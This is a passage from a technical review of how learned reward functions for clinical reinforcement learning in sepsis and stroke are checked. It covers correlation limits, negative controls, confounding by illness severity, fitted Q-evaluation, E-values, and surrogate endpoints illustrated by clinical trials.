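Dey and Zipunnikov (2019), in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R² via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, also find a linear relationship that depends on how common the outcome is. Their formula looks different because they define the correlation without correcting for ties. Other rank correlations have similar limits. Denuit, Mesfioui and Trufin (2016), in *Bounds on Concordance-Based Validation Statistics in Regression Models for Binary Responses*, proved that Kendall's tau cannot exceed 2p(1 − p) when the score is continuous. They warn that a small value may therefore be close to the best possible.

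At the Massachusetts death rate of 15.3%, the largest possible magnitude for Spearman's correlation is 0.62. CN-PR's −0.57 is 91% of that, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.96. This is remarkably high for records that end 48 hours after diagnosis, given that half of the patients who died spent more than 97 hours in intensive care. Some of it may come from measurements taken while a patient was dying or after doctors had stopped active treatment, which identify who died but don't help anyone choose a dose.

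The mortality-only reward slightly exceeds the limit because of ties. If the team had added up its rewards, the return would have only two values, one for survivors and one for deaths, and the correlation would be exactly −1. The correlation of −0.64 implies that they discounted the rewards or averaged them over the length of the record. Survivors with shorter records then have higher returns than survivors with longer ones, but every survivor still ranks above every patient who died, so the AUC is 1. Patients with the same outcome and record length are tied, which reduces the spread of the ranks and increases the magnitude of the correlation. A single tied group containing 37% of the patients would increase it from 0.62 to 0.64.

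### Comparing hospitals with different death rates

In Amsterdam, where 21.9% of patients died, the limit is 0.72. The mortality-only reward reaches −0.76 there, which would require a tied group of about 48% of patients. That is plausible because patients there stayed longer (a median of 100 hours, compared with 63), so more of them would have had records of the maximum length.

Dividing each correlation by its hospital's limit gives the AUC, assuming that few returns are tied and that the patients in the table died at the same rate as the whole group.

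| Reward | Massachusetts: correlation | Massachusetts: AUC | Amsterdam: correlation | Amsterdam: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | −0.57 | 0.96 | −0.69 | 0.98 |
| CN-PR without relevance weights | −0.55 | 0.94 | −0.68 | 0.97 |
| NEWS2 | −0.48 | 0.89 | −0.56 | 0.89 |

The NEWS2 reward separates deaths from survivors equally well in both hospitals. Its correlation with mortality is stronger in Amsterdam only because the death rate is higher there. For CN-PR, the higher death rate would have moved the correlation from −0.57 to about −0.66 even if the AUC had not changed, so it explains most of the apparent improvement.

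The effect is larger in groups with death rates further from 50%. A perfect reward without ties has a correlation of −0.38 at 5% mortality and −0.87 at 50%, so researchers could strengthen their correlation just by testing on equal numbers of deaths and survivors. *Spearman's rho for zero-inflated count data* (2025) notes more generally that the coefficient alone can mislead when a variable has tied values, and that readers need to know the attainable range. For an outcome check, it's simpler to report the AUC, which does not have this limit.

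Even with the correction, the Amsterdam result is evidence that the reward predicts death in a hospital it was not trained on. CN-PR is also so close to the limit in both places that the mortality column is now of little use for choosing between versions of it.

### Shuffled scores

As a negative control, the team shuffled the scores among patients and trained the reward again. The new reward's correlations with outcomes were all below about 0.12 in absolute value. If the method produced correlations regardless of the labels, for example because longer records automatically got lower returns, they should have appeared here too. Tan and colleagues conclude that the original reward's alignment with outcomes did not come from the learning procedure alone, which seems right.

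The control would be more informative with more than one shuffle. With about 5,000 test patients, chance rarely produces a correlation above 0.03, so the control's correlation of 0.12 with vasopressor use is not sampling noise. A reward learned from meaningless labels is still a function of patients' measurements and doses, and most such functions correlate at least slightly with outcomes. A hundred shuffles would show how large these correlations usually are.

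Shuffling the scores doesn't rule out confounding by severity, because it breaks their link to severity along with every other link. If CN-PR had learned only how ill patients were on arrival, its real scores would still correlate strongly with mortality, and the shuffled scores would show almost no correlation.

A stricter version would shuffle scores only among patients who were equally ill at the start. Any remaining correlation would then be due to initial severity. In the invented hospital with 800 mild and 200 severe cases, a network trained on scores shuffled this way could still learn that severe cases do worse, and would separate deaths from survivors with an AUC of 0.78.

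Severity of illness may also explain which doses the reward function favours. The team calculated rewards for doses that patients did not receive. For patients with SOFA scores below 5, the reward fell as the dose rose, while for those with scores above 15, moderate doses earned higher rewards than minimal ones. Tan and colleagues consider this clinically plausible. But a patient with a low SOFA score who gets a large vasopressor dose is probably sicker than the score suggests, as Liu and colleagues found within their clusters of similar patients. A network that learned from such patients' outcomes would assign the large dose a lower reward even if it had helped them.

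### Distance from a policy

To test whether the reward leads to better decisions, the team trained a policy on each reward, using the same learning algorithm and settings. They then checked whether patients did worse when clinicians departed from a policy's recommendations.

For each four-hour window, they took the difference between the recommended and actual dose levels, which run from 0 to 4 for each treatment, and combined the two differences into one distance:

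distance = √((fluid difference)² + (vasopressor difference)²)

A recommendation of no fluid and no vasopressor is at a distance of 5 from an actual dose of level 3 fluid and level 4 vasopressor. The team averaged the distances over each patient's record and used regression to relate the average to outcomes. They adjusted for age, other illnesses and the patient's initial SOFA score, lactate, shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) and ventilation. The adjustment improves on the dose-difference curves used to support the AI Clinician, which had none. Measuring doses in levels also stops a few very large doses from dominating the result.

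As another negative control, they included a policy that picks one of the 25 dose combinations at random. The table shows how each outcome changes when the distance increases by one standard deviation, with 95% intervals.

| Outcome | CN-PR policy, Massachusetts | Random policy, Massachusetts | CN-PR policy, Amsterdam | Random policy, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of death | 0.48 (0.40 to 0.55) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.06) | 0.54 (0.42 to 0.65) | 0.24 (0.12 to 0.37) |
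| Days free of organ support | −0.84 (−0.90 to −0.79) | 0.21 (0.15 to 0.26) | −0.59 (−0.68 to −0.50) | 0.04 (−0.06 to 0.14) |
| Hours to shock resolution | 7.79 (7.05 to 8.54) | −4.17 (−4.84 to −3.50) | 5.64 (4.34 to 6.94) | −3.27 (−4.53 to −2.02) |
| Fluid per window, mL | 60.7 (52.7 to 68.8) | 14.5 (7.1 to 22.0) | 50.2 (36.3 to 64.1) | 2.4 (−12.9 to 17.8) |

In Massachusetts, the odds of death were about 62% higher for each standard deviation of distance from the CN-PR policy (a log-odds coefficient of 0.48). The coefficient was almost the same, 0.50, for both the policy trained on mortality alone and the one trained on SOFA and lactate. CN-PR had the strongest associations with recovery.

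### Why distance from random doses goes with outcomes

Tan and colleagues call the random policy's associations weak or inconsistent, and take this as evidence that variation in treatment alone did not produce the other results. Their argument has some merit, because the random policy's pattern clearly differs from CN-PR's. The two run in opposite directions for organ support in Massachusetts and for shock resolution in both hospitals.

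But a negative control should show no association with outcomes, and the random policy often shows one. In Massachusetts, it has no association with mortality but a statistically significant one with each of the other five outcomes. Its association with time to shock resolution is more than half the size of CN-PR's. In Amsterdam, each standard deviation of distance from random doses is associated with 27% higher odds of death. Random recommendations contain no medical knowledge, so the regression has not removed everything that links clinicians' doses to how ill their patients were.

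The distances between doses may explain this. A patient who receives either neither treatment or the highest level of both is on average 3.2 away from a random recommendation, while a patient who receives the middle level of both is only 1.9 away. The patients furthest from the random policy are therefore a mix of those barely treated and those treated most heavily.

In Massachusetts, clinicians mostly gave low doses, so barely treated patients probably make up most of the distant group. These patients recover quickly, which would explain why greater distance is associated with faster recovery. If heavily treated patients make up more of the distant group in Amsterdam, greater distance would be associated with death instead. Amsterdam's higher mortality and longer stays are consistent with this explanation, but the regression results cannot confirm it.

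The same reasoning applies more directly to CN-PR. Its policy recommends minimal treatment for less ill patients, and moderate fluid with selective use of vasopressors for the sickest. Most departures from it are therefore likely to be cases where clinicians gave more treatment, and the table shows that patients further from the policy did receive considerably more fluid. As with the dose-difference curves, distance from a policy that recommends little treatment largely measures how ill patients were. Tan and colleagues instead interpret the result as a sign that the policy achieves good outcomes with less treatment.

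A policy of never treating anyone would have been a stricter control than random doses. If it also had a mortality coefficient near 0.48 after the same adjustment, CN-PR's coefficient would not be evidence in favour of its policy. Gottesman and colleagues' no-treatment policy had already passed this test without adjustment.

The regression adjusts only for the patient's initial condition, while the distance accumulates over the whole record. Suppose two patients start with identical measurements, and one deteriorates after 20 hours, receives high doses of vasopressor and dies. The regression attributes the death to the difference from the recommended doses, because it has no variable for the deterioration. The OVISS study dealt with this problem by recalculating its weights every hour.

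Tan and colleagues say that their analysis is observational, that confounding may remain, and that the associations are not evidence that a policy is optimal. They add that requiring a discharge summary may have skewed the sample towards well-documented patients. They call for simulations and for silent trials, in which the system makes recommendations that clinicians do not see.

The team avoided off-policy evaluation because each policy was trained on a different reward, which makes the estimated returns hard to compare. This is a good reason not to compare returns, but they could have estimated deaths under every policy instead.

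In Massachusetts, the four rewards have nearly the same order whether ranked by their correlation with mortality or by their policies' mortality coefficients. The mortality-only and SOFA rewards come first (−0.64 and −0.63, both with coefficients of 0.50), followed by CN-PR (−0.57 and 0.48) and NEWS2 (−0.48 and 0.31). This agreement appears to support the outcome check, but severity of illness can strengthen both the correlation and the coefficient. A reward that associates heavy treatment with death will correlate with mortality, and a policy trained on it will recommend lower doses, which puts the sickest patients furthest from its recommendations.

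## Stroke treatment: a reward that carried baseline severity

One way to address confounding by severity is to remove severity from the reward. Kihun Rhee of the medical AI company JLK tried this for stroke treatment in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, and an apparent improvement over clinicians' decisions disappeared.

### The patients and the rewards

The data came from a registry of 129,033 ischaemic stroke patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. In an ischaemic stroke, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. The main analysis covered 44,894 patients who were admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018 and had a recorded outcome at three months.

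The policy chose antithrombotic drugs, which prevent clots, early in the stay and at discharge. Its six options were made up of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, which lower cholesterol. At discharge, 58.9% of patients received two antiplatelet drugs and 2.5% received an anticoagulant alone.

The outcome was the modified Rankin scale, a disability score from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The standard final reward was the negative of the score divided by 6, minus a further 0.3 for death or plus 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. A score of 3 gave −0.5 and death gave −1.3. A smaller reward, for changes in stroke severity over the first 24 hours, was zero for about 80% of patients because the measurement was missing.

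Rhee first tried five families of learning algorithm on the same reward and found no convincing evidence that any of them outperformed the clinicians. The study used 14 reward designs, eight of them preliminary, and a single algorithm for the main comparisons.

### How fitted Q-evaluation works

Importance sampling was not usable here because the learned policy often recommended treatments that clinicians rarely gave, which left an effective sample size of only 94 patients. Rhee relied instead on fitted Q-evaluation, introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019). This method estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy π from then on.

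1. Start with any estimate of Q, such as zero everywhere.
2. For each recorded step, calculate a target, y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)). Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the new policy would choose there. At the last step, the target is just r.
3. Train a model to predict y from the recorded state and action. This model is the new estimate of Q.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the final reward has reached the earliest decisions. With two decisions per patient, two rounds are enough in principle.
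5. Average Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' first states to get the policy's value.

Unlike SARSA, the method behind Raghu and colleagues' mortality curve, fitted Q-evaluation takes the next action from the new policy instead of the records.

Suppose clinicians discharged a patient on two antiplatelet drugs and the final reward was −0.50. The new policy would have chosen an anticoagulant and a statin, and the model predicts a reward of −0.40 based on similar patients who received those drugs. With γ = 0.99 and no earlier reward, the target for the patient's first decision is 0.99 × −0.40 = −0.396. If the patients who received the anticoagulant were less ill in ways the model did not account for, −0.40 is too high, and so is the target for the first decision.

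The rank correlation of 0.89 that supports this method comes from *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021), which compared estimated and true values for 96 policies in a sepsis simulator. Importance sampling reached 0.74. But the simulated patients received treatments at random, so severity could not influence treatment. The method can also fail badly. In *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the estimates had an average correlation of 0.01 with true returns across 32 tasks, which rose to 0.37 with a penalty for overestimation.

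### A gain that grew and then disappeared

With the standard reward, the learned policy's estimated value was 0.0069 higher than the clinicians' (p = 0.048). Rhee then added a penalty for early neurological deterioration, subtracting 0.2 from the reward of any patient whose stroke severity worsened by at least four points within 72 hours. With this penalty, the difference rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

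Even the larger gain is small. One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of 0.0101 is equivalent to about 6 patients in 100 ending one point better. The p-value overstates the evidence because it comes from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients. It mostly measures how stable the calculation is under different splits and random seeds.

The next step was to remove prognosis, meaning the outcome one would expect from a patient's condition before treatment. A patient's final score reflects prognosis, the effect of treatment, and chance or unrecorded factors. Rhee trained a model to predict the score from 743 features, excluding the treatments, and it explained 70% of the variation between patients. The adjusted final reward was

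(predicted score − actual score) / 6

Suppose a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 1, while a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted score of 5 and ends at 3. The original reward is higher for the patient with the mild stroke. The adjusted reward is 0 for that patient and 0.33 for the patient with the severe stroke, who did much better than predicted. Across the registry, the adjustment changed the rank correlation between the final reward and stroke severity on arrival from −0.52 to −0.05.

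The table shows the policy's estimated gain over clinicians under each combination of rewards.

| Deterioration penalty | Original final reward | Adjusted final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.0069 | +0.0033 |
| Original | +0.0101 | −0.0065 |
| Adjusted for predicted risk of deterioration | not reported | +0.0025 |

With both parts of the reward adjusted, the gain was 0.0025 and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291).

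The first two rows form a two-by-two experiment that separates the effect of adjusting the final reward from the effect of adding the penalty. (The paper describes the rows as an original and an adjusted penalty, but its published effects match these four numbers.) Adjusting the final reward lowered the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0167 with it. Rhee attributes the difference to severity entering the reward twice, because severe strokes are more likely both to worsen early and to end in disability.

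The headline figure of 218.6% expresses one drop in the gain as a percentage of another. Switching from the original rewards to the fully adjusted ones lowers the gain by 0.0076, from +0.0101 to +0.0025. Adjusting only the final reward lowers it by 0.0167, which is 218.6% of 0.0076. Adjusting the penalty as well then raises the gain by 0.0090. The percentage is therefore not the share of the gain that confounding explains. It also depends on the order of the adjustments, and the results don't include adjusting only the penalty, which is needed to try the other order.

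### Why the adjustment changed the estimate

In theory, subtracting a baseline prediction does not change a given policy's gain. The prediction depends only on the patient's condition before the first decision, so subtracting it changes the new policy's value and the clinicians' value by the same amount. In the invented hospital with 800 mild and 200 severe cases, mortality is 10% if everybody is treated and 16% if nobody is. Subtracting each patient's expected risk lowers both figures by 12.2 points, so the difference is still 6 points.

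Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding" and distinguishes it from ordinary confounding, in which severity affects who gets which treatment. But severity in the reward cannot create a gain by itself, so something else must have changed the estimate. The learning system may have found a different policy under each reward, or fitted Q-evaluation may not have fully corrected for ordinary confounding. The evaluation model used 421 features, so the prediction from 743 features could remove differences in severity that the model had missed.

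The adjusted reward also left out the extra penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. Those omissions cannot be the whole explanation, because the same pattern appeared in 35,744 patients with one-year outcomes, where the two final rewards differed only in the baseline prediction. Among these patients, the gain fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) to −0.0004 (p = 0.84).

More worryingly, the adjustment may have removed some real benefit. The paper calls all 743 features baseline data. However, it lists discharge disability, discharge severity and length of stay among the variables removed to reach the 421, and the only variables it says were removed to reach the 743 are six treatment indicators, so the 743 may have included them. If the prediction used disability at discharge, the adjustment subtracted any benefit that early treatment had already produced by then. We cannot tell from the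 published results how much of the fall came from this and how much from removing confounding.

An outcome check, by contrast, compares patients instead of policies, so baseline severity in the reward does not cancel out and can produce a strong correlation by itself.

### Double machine learning and other checks

The adjustment is half of double machine learning. The full method predicts both the outcome and the treatment from baseline data and subtracts each prediction from the actual value. It then tests whether patients who received more treatment than expected also did better than expected. Rhee left out the treatment half because about 90% of patients received a statin, so treatment varied too little.

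Using only the outcome half can understate a treatment's effect. Suppose 90% of a group of similar patients receive a drug that improves their score by one point. The predicted score already includes 0.9 points of that benefit, so treated patients seem only 0.1 points better than expected, while untreated patients seem 0.9 points worse. Comparing treated and untreated patients within the group still gives the full one-point effect, but pooling groups with different treatment rates gives a smaller estimate.

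Rhee estimated that this hides at most 27% of the effect, and recovered 74% to 77% of artificial effects added to the data. That loss is too small to explain the 52% fall in the standard gain. But the test changed only the three-month scores, so it would not detect a benefit that adjusting for disability at discharge had removed.

Rhee also ran a check without reinforcement learning, training separate outcome models on patients who received statins and patients who did not. The estimated benefit of statins was 0.21 points before the adjustment and 0.05 after. However, an appendix gives the unadjusted benefit as 0.006 points, apparently for the same model and patients. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so this check adds little support.

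These drugs are mainly meant to prevent new strokes, but a further analysis found no significant reduction in recurrent ischaemic strokes for any of the three treatment comparisons. Disability at three months may therefore be a poor measure of what the drugs do, even without confounding.

### What an E-value measures

The gain of 0.0101 came with an E-value of 18.37, which seems to mean that only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could explain it. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced the measure. Suppose an unrecorded factor multiplies the risk of the outcome by up to a, and differs between the treatment groups by a ratio of up to b. The most it can inflate a risk ratio is

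B = ab / (a + b − 1)

In their example, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed infants to die of respiratory infections. If maternal smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, B would be 8/5 = 1.6. Adjusting for smoking could then reduce the ratio to no less than 3.9/1.6 = 2.4, so smoking could not account for the whole association.

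Setting a = b = E and B = R, the observed risk ratio, gives the E-value formula used in the OVISS study, E = R + √(R(R − 1)). For the infants, E is about 7.3.

The stroke result is a difference in average reward, which has to be converted to a risk ratio before an E-value can be calculated. VanderWeele and Ding divide such a difference by the standard deviation of the outcome to get d, then use R ≈ exp(0.91d). Rhee divided it by the standard error instead and used R = exp(gain / standard error), which gives a risk ratio of about 9.4. The standard error shrinks as data accumulate, so the same gain with four times as much data would have an E-value of about 178. A correctly calculated E-value depends on the size of the effect, so it would not grow without limit as data accumulate.

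The disability score has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, or 0.28 in units of reward. The usual conversion therefore gives d = 0.036, R = 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. A weak unrecorded factor could explain the gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion was non-standard and probably gave values that were too high, but still treats 18.37 as passing the test for unrecorded confounding.

Rhee is also right that the E-value gave no protection because it addresses only factors missing from the analysis. Even a properly calculated E-value will not reveal poor adjustment for severity that is in the records. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that researchers sometimes misuse the measure.

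The required strength is easier to judge when compared with a known factor. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, made this comparison for a link between low income and mortality in 1,461 Americans, and found that the link would remain even if there were an unrecorded factor three times as strong as sex. In a stroke or sepsis study, severity on arrival would be a natural comparison.

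### Checking returns among patients with similar risk

An outcome check can adjust for baseline severity in three steps:

1. Choose a time before the first treatment decision and predict each patient's outcome from data available then. Train the prediction model on other patients, and check that its predicted risks match the observed death rates.
2. Divide patients into bands of similar predicted risk. Within each band, test whether patients with higher returns died less often.
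3. Predict the return from the same baseline data. Subtract the predicted return from the actual return and the predicted risk from the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), then repeat the outcome check on what is left.

The third step subtracts both predictions for the same reason double machine learning does. Any baseline severity left in the return would add variation unrelated to the remaining outcome and make a real association look weaker.

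The table shows an invented reward that passes the ordinary check and fails the adjusted one.

| Predicted risk | Higher return: deaths / patients | Lower return: deaths / patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 / 400 | 5 / 100 |
| 20% | 30 / 150 | 30 / 150 |
| 50% | 20 / 40 | 80 / 160 |
| All | 70 / 590 (11.9%) | 115 / 410 (28.0%) |

Overall, patients with lower returns died more than twice as often, but within each band the death rates are identical. The return therefore adds nothing to what doctors could have predicted on arrival. The baseline predictions give 70 expected deaths in the higher-return group and 115 in the lower-return group, the same numbers as observed. If a reward added information, the higher-return group would have fewer deaths than expected.

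Narrower bands remove more of the differences in severity but leave fewer deaths in each band. The lowest band here has only 25 deaths among 500 patients, so an analysis of it could easily miss a real difference. Researchers can pool the evidence across bands by calculating the AUC only from pairs of patients in the same band.

### What baseline adjustment can miss

Adjustment works only for severity that the baseline data capture. In the invented hospital, misrecording the severity of 2% of patients hid almost all of a treatment's benefit. Missing outcomes can also distort the comparison. The stroke analysis excluded about 4,900 patients with no three-month score, whose strokes were more severe on average (6.8 on the admission scale, compared with 4.0).

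Researchers can calculate how far unrecorded factors might change a policy's estimated value. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) does this when such a factor mainly affects one decision. In a sepsis simulator, its bounds distinguished policies with and without antibiotics up to a confounding strength of 5.6, compared with 1.75 for a simpler method. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) develops bounds for fitted Q methods and applies them to sepsis records from MIMIC-III.

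Adding variables to the prediction can make it worse if treatment has already changed them. Suppose a drug cuts mortality from 40% to 30% entirely by lowering lactate. If the prediction uses lactate measured after the drug, it will give treated patients a risk of 30%. They then die as often as predicted, so the drug seems to do nothing. Inoue and colleagues add that adjusting for a measurement taken after treatment can create a false association if an unrecorded factor affects both that measurement and the outcome.

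They recommend adjusting for pre-treatment variables that affect the outcome, whether or not those variables also affect the treatment. They exclude variables that affect only the treatment, because adjusting for these can amplify any remaining confounding.

The reward can still use later measurements. Liu and colleagues, for example, also tried a process reward equal to the fall in a patient's predicted risk of death over each four-hour window. Such a reward is meant to capture improvement during treatment. But if researchers used the updated predictions to define the risk bands, they would remove that improvement from the comparison between patients.

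Grouping patients into bands by baseline severity, like Tan and colleagues' regression, doesn't account for severity that develops later. A reward that penalises treatment could therefore still pass the correlation check within a band. Correcting for this requires adjusting for severity repeatedly during the stay, as the OVISS study did with hourly weights.

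## Clinical trials that treated a marker of death

Adjusting for severity makes an outcome check fairer, but it can't show what would happen if doctors set out to raise the reward. Randomised trials can show this, and researchers have run them on four quantities that often appear in process rewards (blood pressure, oxygenation, lactate and the SOFA score), counting the deaths in each group.

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces the true outcome in a clinical trial. Trials use surrogates to get an answer sooner or with fewer patients. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a common type of early breast cancer, in which it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, but about 13 years for a fifth to die. A process reward similarly replaces a result that comes late for a learning system.

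### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a test of whether a treatment affects a valid surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. *Identification of surrogate endpoints in patients with locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* lists the four criteria that researchers commonly use to check this:

1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
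2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
4. The surrogate accounts for the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome.

An outcome check tests only the third. For death D, surrogate S and treatment Z, a simple version of the fourth is

P(D | S, Z) = P(D | S)

Patients with the same surrogate value should have the same risk of death, whichever treatment they received. If patients whose blood pressure returns to normal die 10% of the time without a drug and 20% of the time with it, blood pressure fails as a surrogate for death.

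Meeting the fourth criterion doesn't prove that the surrogate caused the benefit. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose a drug gives some severely ill patients a normal blood pressure but saves lives in a different way. The treated patients with normal pressure now include severe cases, which raises their death rate, while the drug's benefit lowers it. If the two effects cancel, blood pressure meets the criterion even though it had nothing to do with the benefit. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a 2024 reporting guideline, describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

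### Correlation across patients and across trials

Buyse and colleagues describe the approach that has largely replaced Prentice's criteria. It measures two correlations. Patient-level surrogacy means that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Measuring trial-level surrogacy takes several randomised trials, because each trial supplies only one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome.

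The table shows four invented trials with 1,000 patients in each group. The marker is a blood test that is either normal or abnormal on the second day.

| Group | Share with normal marker | Mortality if normal | Mortality if abnormal | Overall mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group in every trial | 50% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Treatment A | 70% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Treatment B | 70% | 20% | 70% | 35% |
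| Treatment C | 50% | 5% | 45% | 25% |
| Treatment D | 50% | 15% | 55% | 35% |

Across all 8,000 patients, 11.6% of those with a normal marker died, compared with 52.5% of those with an abnormal one. The difference is at least 40 percentage points in every group, so the marker would easily pass an outcome check. But the correlation between the treatments' effects on the marker and their effects on mortality is exactly zero. Treatments A and B improve the marker by the same amount, but A prevents 50 deaths per 1,000 patients while B causes 50. Treatments C and D have the same two effects on mortality without changing the marker.

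Real markers can behave in almost the same way. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and in some of them the surgeon finds no remaining cancer, which is called a complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse, death and similar events of patients without one (hazard ratio 0.44). But the treatments' effects on complete response explained only 3% of the variation in their effects on these events (95% interval 0 to 25%).

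Other surrogates do much better. In eight trials of a targeted breast cancer drug, effects on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. The two measures overlap, since a death counts as an event in both.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why a marker can predict a patient's outcome but not a treatment's effect on outcomes. The treatment may affect survival in ways that don't involve the marker. Another factor, such as the severity of the disease, may influence both the marker and survival. Or doctors may respond to the marker, for example by giving stronger drugs after surgery to patients whose tumours did not disappear, which narrows the difference in survival.

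A surrogate can also fail over time because doctors change how they respond to it. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until a tumour grew explained 98% of treatment effects on survival when doctors had only one kind of drug to try next. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more drugs had become available, it explained 46%.

### Blood pressure and 546C88

In septic shock, the body produces too much nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. In a trial of 312 patients, doctors adjusted the dose of 546C88 or a placebo to keep average blood pressure at 70 mmHg while trying to withdraw other drugs that raise blood pressure.

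Bakker, Grover and colleagues (2004), in *Administration of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor NG-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)*, reported that 546C88 could promote the resolution of shock, the trial's main goal. Watson, Grover and colleagues (2004), in *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor*, found that both groups kept a median pressure of at least 70, and that patients on 546C88 needed less of the other vasopressors. But the treated patients' hearts pumped less blood, so less oxygen reached their organs.

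A larger trial then measured survival in 797 patients at 124 intensive care units. *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (López et al., 2004) reports that 259 of 439 patients on 546C88 (59%) died within 28 days, compared with 174 of 358 on placebo (49%). That is about one extra death for every ten patients treated. The investigators stopped the trial early. Cardiovascular deaths made up a larger share of deaths in the drug group than in the placebo group.

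*Association of arterial blood pressure and vasopressor load with septic shock mortality* (Dünser, Ruokonen and colleagues, 2009) studied the 290 patients in the trial's placebo group whose blood pressure averaged at least 70 mmHg during shock. Among them, higher pressure had no association with survival. The relative risk of death was 0.99 for each extra mmHg, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.04. A reward for pressure above 70 would therefore have failed an outcome check in these patients. This complicates the conclusion that blood pressure predicts survival and that raising it killed people.

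Vasopressor dose, however, strongly predicted death, even after adjustment for severity. A reward for keeping blood pressure at 70 with as little vasopressor as possible would probably have passed the check. It would also have favoured 546C88, if the drug reduced the need for other vasopressors in the larger trial as it had in the smaller one. Tan and colleagues' definition of shock resolution, 12 hours without vasopressors or low blood pressure, has the same weakness.

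The circulation component of the SOFA score is 4 for a patient on a high dose of norepinephrine and 0 for a patient with normal blood pressure and no vasopressor. The scale doesn't count 546C88, so switching a patient from norepinephrine to 546C88 could improve the score by up to four points.

Doctors later tried the same compound in 398 patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* reports that it raised blood pressure but had no clinical benefit, and the investigators stopped that trial early too.

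### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment does harm even though it improves a marker that is correlated with better outcomes. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known case, which involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. Patients who had irregular beats more often were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drugs reduced the irregular beats, but follow-up trials found that the drugs increased cardiac deaths. Treatment B in the invented trials is another case.

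*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that the paradox can occur even when the correlation is perfect. Suppose untreated patients live for exactly 10 days per point on some marker, and treated patients live 30 days less than that because the drug is toxic. The correlation is 1 in both groups. If the drug raises a patient's marker by two points, the patient gains 20 days but loses 30 to toxicity, and so dies 10 days sooner.

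The paradox can also occur when the drug has no side effects and the marker affects survival. Suppose raising a marker cuts mortality from 40% to 30% in 800 patients but increases it from 40% to 60% in another 200. Raising the marker in everyone would prevent 80 deaths and cause 40, so on average a higher marker saves lives. But if a drug raises the marker only in the 200 patients harmed by the increase, the average marker level rises and 40 more patients die.

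A drug may also fail to help most patients even when most benefit at each step, a problem that *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) examines. If a drug improves the marker in 60 of 100 patients, and a better marker would help 60 of the 100, as few as 20 patients may be in both groups.

The last two examples imply that a reward function can fail this way even if it correlates better with mortality. Researchers also need to know how each available treatment changes the reward, and in which patients.

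### Oxygenation and the size of each breath

Acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) is a severe lung injury in which fluid fills the air sacs and too little oxygen reaches the blood. In the 1990s, doctors disagreed about how much air a ventilator should deliver with each breath. The ARDS Network (2003), a group of hospitals that ran trials of ARDS treatments, told US regulators that the choice was between competing goals. Large breaths were better for keeping oxygen and carbon dioxide at normal levels, but animal studies suggested that they overstretched and injured the lungs.

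The network randomised 861 patients to breaths of about 12 or 6 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight. According to *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000), 39.8% of patients given the larger breaths died, compared with 31.0% of those given the smaller ones. The true difference may be somewhat smaller. Washington University Emergency Medicine's *Critical Review Form* (2018) notes that 12 mL per kilogram was more than doctors typically used and that the investigators stopped the trial early, both of which can exaggerate a benefit.

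Relias Media's *Ventilator Use in Acute Lung Injury and Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* reports that the patients with smaller breaths needed higher oxygen concentrations during the first several days. Their carbon dioxide was also slightly higher. A reward for good blood gases would therefore have favoured the larger breaths, and so would a penalty for high oxygen concentrations, such as the one in medR's ventilation reward.

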